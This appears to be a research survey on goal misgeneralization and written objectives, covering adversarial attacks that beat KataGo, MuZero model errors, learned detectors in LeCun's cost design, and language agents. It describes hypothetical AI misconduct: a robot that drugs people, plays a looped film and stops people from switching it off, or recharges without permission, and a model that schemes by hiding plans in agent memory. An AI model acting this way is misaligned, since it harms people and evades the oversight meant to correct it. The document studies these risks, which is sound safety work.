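KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, trains its policy to imitate its own tree search. Without search, the policy plays about as well as a top-100 European player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat this search-free policy in 99.9% of games, using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training.

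The opponent won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points, then passing too, which ended the game. Amateurs beat this opponent easily. KataGo's designers had given it the correct scoring rules, but the policy doesn't use them when it chooses a move. A search that followed KataGo's pass and the opponent's reply would have reached the end of the game and found a loss.

Letting KataGo examine even 8 positions per move cut the opponent's win rate to 15%, though a slower version of the opponent that simulated KataGo's search still won 88% of games. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version. The failure looks like a misplaced habit that presumably did no harm in ordinary games, and nothing suggests that the policy was pursuing another goal.

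### Beating KataGo while it searches

Wang and colleagues then trained a second opponent, this time against a version of KataGo that could search. This opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures it. They trained the opponent with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and like the first opponent, it loses to human amateurs.

KataGo's search uses the real rules of Go and the correct win condition, so its losses don't come from a learned world model or a wrong objective. The table gives the attacker's win rate for different search budgets, measured in positions searched per move. At 4,096 positions, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. For the rows after the first four, the researchers adapted or retrained the attacker to beat each defended program.

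| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | None | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
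| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo with more such training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo with more such training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Go program with a different network design | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

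The results at 1 million and 10 million positions come from only 50 games each, and the 17.5% figure comes from 40, so they are rough. Still, the trend is clear that search makes the original KataGo harder to beat, but it loses most games even after a huge increase in search.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's critic put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the opponent captured the ring. This is evidence of an error, because a critic that had learned to value rings for their own sake would probably not have lowered its estimate as the capture approached. KataGo's critic seems to track winning, as its designers intended, but badly misjudges whether a ring is safe. The written objective can't correct this, because the planner applies it only to positions where the game is over, and the search usually stops long before then.

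Other Go programs have the same weakness, and humans can exploit it too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had adopted, was to start a small fraction of training games from ring positions. The resulting program reliably beat the old attacker, but new attackers learned to win with rings of different shapes. Another attacker, which didn't use rings, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It got KataGo to give away two stones, which a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from winning back. This mistake is harder to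 explain, because the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without that rule.

For the second defence, the researchers alternately trained attackers and defenders for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Training and search together protected the defender against this attacker, though the attacker from the last round did much better.

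The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the blind spot came from how a convolutional network processes the board. The new program still lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program playing itself may never meet an opponent that exploits a weakness they both have. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program, since defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the attacks on KataGo among the imperfections of such programs.

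### Training the model and the critic together

AlphaZero plans with the real rules of the game, but MuZero has to learn a world model. Training adjusts the model, critic and policy together to better predict rewards, the value of the agent's position and the moves its search selects. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the predicted next state has no training target of its own. The model can therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect the reward, value and move predictions, such as the pattern on a wall, which is one of the method's attractions.

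MuZero's learned model, like any learned model of reward, could come to predict reward from redness in the red-door mazes. MuZero's planner compares plans using predicted rewards, so the designers' rule that only doors count affects training but not the choice of a move. TD-MPC2 also plans with predicted rewards. An agent can therefore have an explicit planner but no written objective when it acts. If it chased red objects because its model predicted reward from redness, it would be following a learned preference inside the model, which is a case of goal misgeneralization.

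*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a mild smoothness assumption, training a model on a version of MuZero's objective also pushes it to give correct values for the agent's own policy. This guarantee doesn't cover plans that the agent would rarely try.

He and colleagues tested how far the accuracy extends. They trained 80 MuZero agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft or play the Atari game Breakout. The agents' models predicted rewards well for a few steps, but the errors grew as plans became longer or less typical of the agent. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents later learned.

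The researchers then let the planner search without the policy prior or the critic. With the learned model, this search partly worked on the pole task but failed completely on the other two. Restoring the prior helped, partly because it kept the search among familiar plans, where the model was more accurate. The policy prior is therefore hard to judge as a safety risk, because it can keep the planner from finding good plans but can also stop it from exploiting the model's mistakes.

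The errors in these experiments look like ordinary mistakes rather than the pursuit of a different goal, since the failed searches were bad at the task. Still, such errors make the agent depend on its learned policy. In earlier work described by He and colleagues, planning with a trained MuZero did little better in most domains than using the policy alone. Much of such an agent's behaviour comes from the policy, whatever the planner is supposed to pursue.

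It is unclear how far this applies to LeCun's architecture, because his paper never says that designers should train all the modules together. When a reader of *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* pointed this out, its author acknowledged it but still expected some joint training, because the configurator would have to learn how to adjust the other modules.

### Planners that receive a new goal

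A world model can absorb habits even if its designers train it only to predict what happens next. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, trace the problem to recordings of experts at work. Let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the expert takes that action. The recordings then follow the pattern

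$$T^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\int T(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,da$$

A model can fit this pattern well without using the action. For example, if experts in a corridor turned left toward a red door 99 times out of 100, a model that always predicted a step to the left would be right 99% of the time. If a planner then used the model to predict the result of a step to the right, the model would still predict a step to the left. Every plan would have the same predicted outcome, so the written objective could not distinguish between them.

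Nam and colleagues tested this with eight new tasks based on four common ones. In one of the common tasks, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, so the recordings nearly always show it moving toward the block. In the new version, Avoid-T, the agent has to keep away from the block. The rules of motion are the same, and each position and action appears in the recordings, but many of the combinations are rare.

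World models trained only on the original tasks consistently had trouble with the new combinations. Models that received the exact positions of objects also did worse on the new tasks, so errors in processing the images weren't the only cause. However, the planner carried out 25 steps between observations, and observing more often might have corrected some of the mistakes.

This is the closest test so far of whether a planner with a learned model can change goals, but poor performance alone is a failure of capability. To demonstrate goal misgeneralization, researchers would also have to show that the agent competently pursued the old goal, for instance by continuing to push the block into position. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this in their experiments with learned policies. For their version of Keys and Chests, they reported the average number of keys the agent carried. The agent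 could reach at most three chests in the critical levels, so carrying more than three keys would suggest that it was putting too much weight on collecting them. But neither their agents nor Brown and Young's had a planner.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that generate their own intermediate targets and plan how to reach them. Because the learned generator may produce impossible or unhelpful targets, the paper proposes training a separate estimator to reject them, and argues that this reduces both goal misgeneralization and capability failures. The estimator is also learned, so the protection depends on how well its judgements carry over to new situations.

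### Searching further, or without a learned policy

Supporters of written objectives can reply that all these failures come from shortcuts, which designers can rely on less. In the maze, one extra step of search was enough to make the agent choose the door. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that looking $H$ steps ahead reduces the planner's dependence on an accurate critic to at most $\gamma^{H-1}$ times that of an agent that simply follows the critic, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later step. With $\gamma=0.99$, this guarantees a reduction of only about 2% at $H=3$, but about 63% at $H=100$.

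However, longer plans give errors in the world model more time to build up, and the same theorem contains a term for these errors that can grow with $H$. Looking further ahead therefore helps only if the model stays accurate that far, and MuZero's models didn't. Even with a perfect model, the computation can become impractical. KataGo needs more than an hour per move to search 10 million positions on high-end consumer hardware, and even with that much search it lost 72% of its games against the ring attack.

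Designers can also leave out the learned policy and sample many action sequences instead, as V-JEPA 2 does with its robot arms. Lin and colleagues describe two earlier such systems, PETS and PlaNet, as precise on short tasks but hard to scale to complicated bodies. For a humanoid with 61 controls, trying just two settings of each would give more than two quintillion combinations for a single step. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that removing the policy prior from an agent like MuZero can make it fail outright, so designers would also need a world model that is accurate for unfamiliar plans.

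Exact search can replace the critic in narrow problems. The solvers in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* work out whether a group of stones can survive by searching only the part of the board that affects the answer. They solved 83 local puzzles, rather than complete games, on the full-sized board, and their answers can be used to check programs like KataGo.

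How much this matters depends on what people want agents to do. A car that could reliably predict the next 30 seconds of traffic would be very useful, and it might need neither a critic nor a learned policy. An agent running a company for a year can't search through every action over that time, so it will need a learned estimate of which situations are promising.

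## When the written objective depends on learned features

Even if an agent could search every plan to its end, and so needed no critic or learned policy, its planner would still have to tell whether a predicted state contains a door. The maze examples have mostly assumed a correct test for doors, but a camera supplies only pixels, and writing a rule by hand that recognizes every kind of door from pixels would be extremely hard. Designers would more likely train a network to recognize doors and write a cost function that uses its output.

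The fourth premise of the argument for written objectives is that people write the whole objective and training changes no part of it. When the objective uses a trained detector, people write the formula, but training determines what counts as a door.

### A door detector trained on red doors

Let $D(s)$ be the detector's score for state $s$, from 0 for "certainly not a door" to 1 for "certainly a door". The designers write the cost of a plan with $T$ steps as

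$$T+20\,\bigl(1-D(s_T)\bigr)$$

The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step and up to 20 more for ending somewhere that doesn't look like a door. The world model predicts perfectly, the planner examines every plan, and there is no critic. However, the detector's training images came from mazes where every door was red and nothing else was. The scores below are invented examples of what such a detector might give in the test maze.

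| Where the plan ends | Steps | Detector's score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting square | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Blue door | 4 | 0.3 | 18 |
| Red object | 2 | 0.9 | 4 |

The agent walks to the red object. A correct detector would have given the blue door a total of 4 and the red object 22.

When a critic caused the same mistake, searching a little further corrected it. That doesn't work here, because the planner has already considered the route to the blue door, predicted it correctly and rejected it. Further search could even make things worse. If the light on a patch of floor 3 steps away makes it score 0.98, a plan that ends there has a cost of only 3.4, and a thorough planner will find it.

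Experience doesn't help either. High recorded costs can correct a bad critic, but this agent's records come from the detector, so they show a low cost. A critic trained on them would also learn to predict a low cost for red objects, and LeCun's rule that the intrinsic cost must never change would preserve the error.

### A frozen score for human welfare

Some terms in LeCun's intrinsic cost need no learned detector, because a robot can measure its battery charge or the force on its arm directly. But he also suggests that the cost be low when the robot perceives joy in people nearby and high when it perceives their pain, and no simple sensor can measure either.

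LeCun's paper does not explain how the cost module would recognize joy or pain. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes guesses at a method and invites LeCun to correct him. The robot moves around, perhaps at random, while its camera records. People rate each video frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, whether people nearby are experiencing joy, and whether someone is in pain. The designers combine these ratings into one score, counting pain negatively, and train a network to predict it. They then freeze the network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and install it in the intrinsic cost alongside terms for hunger, pain and curiosity.

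The robot could go wrong even if this network predicted the ratings perfectly. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips so that they thank it deliriously. The example is an illustration, not a prediction. If the designers add the first four ratings and subtract the one for pain, a pleasant evening rated 8, 7, 9 and 3, with 1 for pain, scores 26. The heroin scenario scores 39, the maximum. The fault lies in the five questions people wrote, so this would be an ordinary failure of outer alignment.

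His other example depends on the network's errors. The robot discovers that films of happy people raise the score, so it starts making its own. While adjusting the settings, it finds that certain textures produce extraordinarily high scores, and it plays a film of them on a loop. If people might switch off the film, the robot has a reason to stop them.

In the comments on the essay, one reader proposed a better target, which was how people would judge an outcome if they were properly informed and not coerced or manipulated. Byrnes agreed that it is easy to improve on the original list, but he knew of no version that would give strong reason to trust the agent. The proposal also requires more of the objective to be learned. Recognizing a smile is fairly simple, but predicting the judgement of informed, unmanipulated people requires a sophisticated learned model of human beings. Describing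 what people want more faithfully may therefore leave less of the objective for designers to write themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are too complex, and mostly too implicit, for a mathematical utility function to capture. Organisms judge situations with many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, and the paper argues that no single function can replace them. Byrnes guesses that the human brain's counterpart to an intrinsic cost would fit into hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, although nobody knows what those lines are. If he is right, people might one day write such a cost, but neither view helps designers write one now.

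### Leventov's proposed changes

Roman Leventov's reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's design. The main addition is an "Altruism Controller", a module that tracks how much the social terms in the cost contribute to the agent's plans compared with the terms for power, resources and novelty. The normal balance depends on the level of planning. Saving energy may reasonably dominate the choice of how to move an arm, but a plan for a whole day should depend more on whether people will be happy at the end of it. If power, resources or novelty contribute unusually heavily to a plan, or the situation is completely new, the controller triggers more planning at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the actor.

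Leventov concedes that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. The controller can also miss a bad plan when the learned score is wrong. The looped film earns an enormous social score, so the controller would treat it as an exceptionally altruistic plan. Only the trigger for new situations might catch it.

He also suggests adding components to the critic that check whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science, psychology and other disciplines. He admits that people disagree about these standards, that a network might not be able to learn them by imitation, and that the project would be enormous. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinions mattered, he still wouldn't know what code to write.

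### How search finds a detector's mistakes

A planner tends to pick plans that a detector has scored too favourably, just as it does with a critic, so even a detector that rarely errs on ordinary images can be unsafe. Suppose the detector wrongly gives a near-perfect score to one predicted state in 100,000, and each plan ends in an independently drawn state. A planner that examines 1,000 plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a state. If it examines a million, the chance is above 99.99%.

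*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a "helper", a network that supports or supervises it, if its optimization depends directly on the helper's output than if the helper only inspects it from outside. More computing power also makes an exploit easier to find. A detector inside the cost function is therefore the most exposed to exploitation.

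Designers could keep a second detector out of the cost and use it only to check the planner's chosen plan. This works best if the agent stops when a plan is rejected. If the planner instead keeps proposing plans until one passes, the procedure selects plans that fool both detectors.

Another option is to penalize states unlike those in the training data. Byrnes sees some promise in this but expects the obvious versions to severely limit an agent's ability to learn and do research. The maze shows a simpler problem. The blue door and the red object are both unfamiliar, so a penalty large enough to keep the agent away from the object might also keep it away from the door.

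### Should an agent pursue an evaluation at all?

Some alignment researchers have argued since 2022 that designers should not build agents whose aim is to find highly rated plans, because no evaluator will be good enough. Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds. A planner proposes plans, and an evaluator estimates how many diamonds each would produce. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and the evaluator will badly overrate some of them. This could happen even if the evaluator were a group of people who spent thousands of years on each plan, because a plan's description might manipulate them. A planner that always finds the highest-rated plan will then choose one that only appears to produce diamonds.

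The evaluator can err while the agent is still comparing plans internally, so the argument doesn't require the agent to tamper with any hardware. The argument doesn't apply to an evaluator that accepts only a few plans people have chosen in advance, but an agent with that evaluator cannot discover a plan nobody thought of.

These researchers prefer an agent that values diamonds directly, considers a few plans at a time, and treats the possibility of fooling itself as a threat to making diamonds. They contrast a child who wants to work hard with one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and who therefore has something to gain by deceiving her.

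Critics ask how the first child came to value hard work. The same upbringing might have produced a child who values difficult tasks, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Likewise, training with diamonds might produce an AI that values pictures of diamonds or clear quartz. This is a serious problem for replacing a written objective with the alternative, because the agent would have to learn its values in training, and the written objective was meant to remove the uncertainty about which values training produces.

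Critics also point out that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the planner using it can't find its errors. They add that considering three plans instead of a million isn't automatically safer, since something has to generate the three. People consider very few plans and still talk themselves into dangerous ideologies. Defenders of the argument reply that a slightly wrong value doesn't necessarily ruin an agent's behaviour, whereas one wildly overrated plan is enough to mislead an exhaustive planner.

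After a long exchange, one defender agreed that neither design was obviously more promising but still favoured direct values on balance. The critic leaned toward evaluators for cases where designers don't yet know what they want and need the AI to help them find out. The objection has little force for a planner that compares a handful of simple routes, but much more for an agent that can invent new technology, because such an agent can reach states for which nobody has tested the evaluator.

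### A fixed cost that reads changing features

One reader objected that in LeCun's design, the cost module would receive features from perception and the world model, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the score model's errors, but replied that people would then have to label internal features they might not understand. For example, if someone feels physically well but is distressed, the features might represent either state, depending on which the agent is modelling at that moment, and the right label would differ. Byrnes also objected that the features would keep changing as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed fixed.

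Suppose the world model represents each square with two numbers, the first high for doors and the second high for walls. A door is $(0.9,0.1)$ and a wall is $(0.1,0.9)$. The frozen cost falls as the first number rises, so the agent heads for doors. If further training swaps the two numbers in both the features and the network that predicts them, the predictions remain just as accurate, but the agent now heads for walls.

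The same applies to any rotation $R$ of the features. If $z$ is the true feature vector and $\hat z$ the predicted one, then

$$\lVert Rz-R\hat z\rVert=\lVert z-\hat z\rVert,\qquad\text{but in general}\qquad C(Rz)\neq C(z)$$

where the double bars now denote ordinary distance. Prediction error alone therefore gives training no reason to keep the features in the form that the cost expects. A sudden, complete swap is unlikely, but gradual drift could have the same effect, and the prediction error would not reveal it.

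V-JEPA 2's planner avoids the problem because its designers froze the encoder. Its goal is also a picture, which passes through the same encoder as the camera image, so a swap would affect both in the same way. But a rule against causing pain is harder to capture in a picture than a cup on a shelf.

Freezing the features also prevents the agent from refining the concepts its cost depends on. Designers could instead retrain the detector whenever the features change, but then the cost would no longer be immutable, and each round of training could introduce a new error. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, Leventov treats immutability as a matter of degree. He suggests that a world model's high-level concepts might have to stay nearly constant over any five-year period, so that people and safety checks could keep up. This might suit a household robot, but it would severely restrict an agent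 meant to do science, where the goal is often to develop new concepts.

### Older theory about goals and models

Researchers studied these difficulties in the abstract long before LeCun's proposal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) begins with agents that calculate utility, the score they try to maximize, from their own observations. Ring and Orseau had argued that such an agent would use a "delusion box", a device that lets it choose what it observes. By their argument, if an agent expects an average reward of 0.8 from honest work and 1 from the box, it will choose the box once it is more than about 83% sure that the box exists.

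Hibbard's solution was to calculate utility from a learned model of the environment. Let $h$ be the history of the agent's actions and observations, $q$ the model it has learned from them, and $z$ a possible history of the model's internal states. Then

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

The agent averages utility over the possible situations, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it. If the goal is for John Smith to be healthy and the model assigns this a probability of 0.7, the average utility is 0.7.

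In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains three on/off variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent receives a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third variable. Hibbard shows that the agent would not overwrite its observations, even though it could. The variables follow a pattern that breaks at random about once in 100 steps, so the agent needs unaltered observations to keep estimating the third one.

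The designers don't know in advance what the learned model will look like, so they have to write specifications, such as a name, a description or some photographs, which a matching algorithm connects to structures in the model. Hibbard assumes that such algorithms exist. In his example, the specification is "the variable that is not observed", which works because exactly one variable is unobserved. He acknowledges that a specification might match nothing or several things, and that the match may change as the agent learns. He still expects the approach to work for agents designed for the physical world, because designers know a good deal about that world.

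The maze agent could satisfy Hibbard's formula and still fail. After the agent trains only with red doors, its model might contain a single variable for both "door" and "red", because the two always appeared together. The specification "door" would then match that variable. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which develops the same proposal, points out that a utility function based on a learned model must depend on the entire history, because the model does. Two agents with identical written specifications could therefore have different utility functions after different experiences.

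*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) addresses the other problem, a change in the model's concepts. An *ontology* is the set of states and objects in an agent's model. Suppose an agent trained in classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid this problem, but de Blanc rejects that approach because people care about the world rather than the readings themselves, and an agent might manipulate the readings.

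He proposes translating each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If $U$ is the old utility function and $\phi$ the translation, the new utility is the average of $U$ over the old states, weighted by the probabilities $\phi$ assigns to them. He looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

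In his test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five squares. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third squares. Only the right-hand square had any utility after the translation, so the agent's goal was preserved.

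This case is easy because the agent's sensors can identify the ends of the corridor. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one, although nobody had decided that the middle square was half as good. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it becomes impractical for large models.

### A detection error that acts like a learned goal

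The door detector assigns scores to images and doesn't need to search for anything, so it has no mesa-objective. Byrnes treats the corresponding errors in his score model as part of outer alignment, because they make the cost differ from what the designers intended. But the agent as a whole pursued doors in training and competently pursues red objects in a new maze, which fits the behavioural definition of goal misgeneralization. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the fault is in the specified objective and training produced it.

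The written objective was supposed to determine whether the agent should go to doors or to red things, whatever colour the training doors were. With a learned detector, this depends on the training images, so the off-distribution ambiguity returns. Hubinger and colleagues' caveat about objectives learned by predicting reward therefore also applies to a written cost with a learned input.

Supporters can reasonably reply that recognizing doors is a much narrower problem than learning what to want. Designers can test a detector on ten thousand pictures of blue doors without running the agent, and they can replace the detector if it fails. A goal spread through the weights of a policy is much harder to isolate. This advantage is real for doors, though designers can only test the images they think of, and a planner may lead the agent to images they didn't test. The advantage is smaller for pain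 or informed consent, because people may disagree about the correct labels.

### Objectives that need no learned detector

In a few kinds of task, designers can write the whole objective. Hibbard's example is chess, where they know the environment completely and can program both the model and the utility function. The definition of checkmate applies to any board, including one that never appeared in training. KataGo's objective was also fully written, with correct scoring rules, and its defeats came from its learned critic and policy.

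Measured quantities such as a battery's charge also qualify, at least when designers care about the quantity itself. A planner also needs predictions of future charge, which may come from a learned model, but later readings show whether they were right. If the detector is the only measure of pain, there is no similar check on a prediction that someone will be in pain.

Such an objective can still be dangerous. Byrnes points out that a robot with a strong drive to keep its battery full has reason to worry that people might not recharge it. It might charm them into recharging it, or arrange to recharge without permission. Removing the battery term would not be enough to make the objective safe, because many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference.

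Formal specifications suit tasks whose results a program can check exactly. To specify a sorted list, designers can require the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A few lines of code can test this for any list. If the designers forget to require the same items, an empty list passes, but they can find that mistake by reading the specification.

Designers can sometimes make a physical task more like these. For example, they could put a radio tag on every door in a building and write a cost function that depends on the distance to the nearest tag. The agent would then go to the blue door as readily as to a red one, regardless of which mazes it had trained in, but it would also go to a tag that wasn't on a door, such as a spare in a drawer.

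## Language-model agents with goals written in plain words

A *language agent* is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to pursue a goal stored as text. Designers can now write that goal as an ordinary sentence, such as "go to the nearest door, whatever its colour". This is possible because language models can interpret such a request as a person would, taking "door" to mean a door and not a spare radio tag in a drawer.

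The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language-model agents with goals written in plain words are much easier to align than agents trained by reward.

### The case for goals in plain words

The main example is Smallville, a simulated town where every resident is a language agent built on GPT-3.5. Each resident starts with a short text about its job, relationships and goals. The surrounding program records the resident's observations as sentences, has the language model rate their importance, and sometimes prompts it to draw general conclusions. Every day, the program gives the model the most relevant sentences and prompts it for a plan, which the model can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up one day with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to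 vote for him. By the evening, everyone in town was talking about his chances.

Stating a goal in words can avoid mistakes that designers make when they express what they want as a formula. One team trying to train an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the red brick over, which raised its underside without stacking it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that designers could tell a language agent to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, and that GPT-4 can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it.

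They also expect a language agent to distinguish means from ends. Agents trained by reward had learned to hoard keys they couldn't use. Suppose designers tell a language agent to open chests and explain that keys are useful for this. If it then finds itself among many keys and few chests, it should take only as many keys as it needs, because the model knows that spare keys don't open anything. One reader of the argument tried a version of this on GPT-4, explaining that any key would open any chest but only once, and GPT-4 described taking just two keys. (Describing a sensible plan is easier than sticking to one through a long game.)

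Similarly, even if colour and shape always go together in a language agent's surroundings, its designers can say which they mean. In the red-door maze, the words "whatever its colour" would be enough.

People can read a language-model agent's stored goals and plans. The language model's internal calculations remain obscure, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare them to the activity of neurons in a brain, which we don't need to understand to explain what someone is doing and why.

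### From 10% to 0.05% or 1.9%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate what this might mean for the risk that people lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with catastrophic results. They start from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, who divided the risk into steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. His figures multiply to about 10%, given that someone builds AGI.

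| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that rarely seeks power is much harder to build than AGI that performs as well without this safeguard | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
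| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The two philosophers judge that language agents reduce the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". They get the 0.05% figure by taking "very substantially" to mean dividing by ten and "moderately" to mean dividing by two. For the 1.9% figure, they take the terms to mean reductions of only a half and a quarter. The total risk falls 200-fold in the first calculation and about fivefold in the second, solely because they assign different numbers to the same two terms. Overall, they think the risk falls roughly tenfold.

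The reductions also include a prediction that developers will mostly choose language agents, because they are more capable, easier to use and easier to explain than the alternatives. The third step also depends on oversight. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect people, or weaker AI systems, to read the agents' stored plans and disable any agent that plans to seek power.

### A goal without a scoring function

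Unlike a planner with a coded cost, a language agent has no program that scores predicted states. Its goal is one of the inputs to a trained network, which produces the next piece of text:

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid g,h_t)$$

Here $g$ is the sentence that states the goal, $h_t$ is everything else the model receives at step $t$ (memories, messages, the results of earlier actions), $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $a_t$ is the text the model produces, which may be a plan or a command. The symbol $\sim$ means the program draws $a_t$ from the probabilities the network assigns.

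The sentence affects the agent's behaviour only because training gave the network a disposition to follow instructions, and training also determines how much influence the sentence has relative to everything in $h_t$. The formula does not calculate how well an outcome fits the sentence. With random weights, "go to the door" would produce gibberish, and if the network had been trained to do the opposite of every request, the same sentence would send the agent away from the door.

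Almost none of the five premises behind the argument for written objectives apply to a language-model agent whose goal is written in plain words. The agent has no separate planner. The same network predicts the consequences of actions and chooses which to take, and nothing ranks the actions by predicted cost. People write the goal, but training determines how the agent interprets it. The agent is therefore closer to LeCun's fast Mode-1 policy, with the written goal as an extra input, than to his planner.

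Dependence on training does, however, help an agent fill in what its designers forgot to write. For example, a language model can learn from its training text that people don't want to walk through a door into a lift shaft. The agent is therefore more likely to interpret its goal as the designers meant it, although they have less assurance that it will act on that interpretation.

Readers raised versions of this problem soon after Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted the argument online. One imagined an agent whose program stores the opposite of each task and reverses it again later, which would mislead anyone who read its memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that you can always work out from a particular agent's architecture how to translate its stored text. This works for a reversal in the program's code, which people can inspect, but not for one that training has put into the weights.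 Another reader thought that a language model simulates something like a human being, with human-like goals that nobody has stated. This reader wrote that we may know roughly what those goals are, but asked how we can tell whether that rough knowledge is good enough.

A written goal can also fail to cover a situation the agent meets. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent that mines the seabed, out of contact with people, and discovers an intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They concede that the agent might dangerously carry on mining and that this could count as goal misgeneralization. They add that a human miner might do the same, and that the agent would probably still give reasons that people could read.

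### Whether the model knows it is driving an agent

A future language model that has developed its own goals might, when asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, produce a plan that secretly serves those goals instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead and doesn't know how its answers would affect the agent's actions. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so to carry out a long plan it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

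In the discussion under the post, a co-author asked readers to imagine being GPT-4, which receives prompts from a huge number of users and forgets each one. Now and then, a prompt asks how someone with certain beliefs and desires would act. To manipulate the agent behind such a prompt, the model would have to work out that the prompt came from an agent, devise a plan, and store it so that a later copy could find it but people could not.

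One critic considered the first step easy. The model can guess that it is running in a loop if its prompt lists several ideas it would have tried first and explains why each one failed. The critic also expected developers to train the model on its own attempts at hard tasks, which would teach it how its answers affect the agent. The model might not need hidden notes, because a situation that leads one copy of the model to a plan will probably lead the next copy to the same plan.

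A model with a learned preference for red things could choose the red object afresh at every step without knowing that it was part of an agent and without writing anything down, because its weights would carry the preference from one call to the next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reply addresses a model that schemes, and it doesn't rule out a model whose plans are merely biased towards what it prefers.

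Another reader pointed out that developers already adjust models using feedback on longer tasks, and would soon train versions specifically to act as agents. One of the philosophers answered that a model trained in this way and left to run by itself is "something quite different from a language agent", and that showing other designs to be unsafe doesn't refute a claim about language agents. The reader accepted the distinction but noted that the estimate of catastrophe risk assumes developers will mostly build the safe kind.

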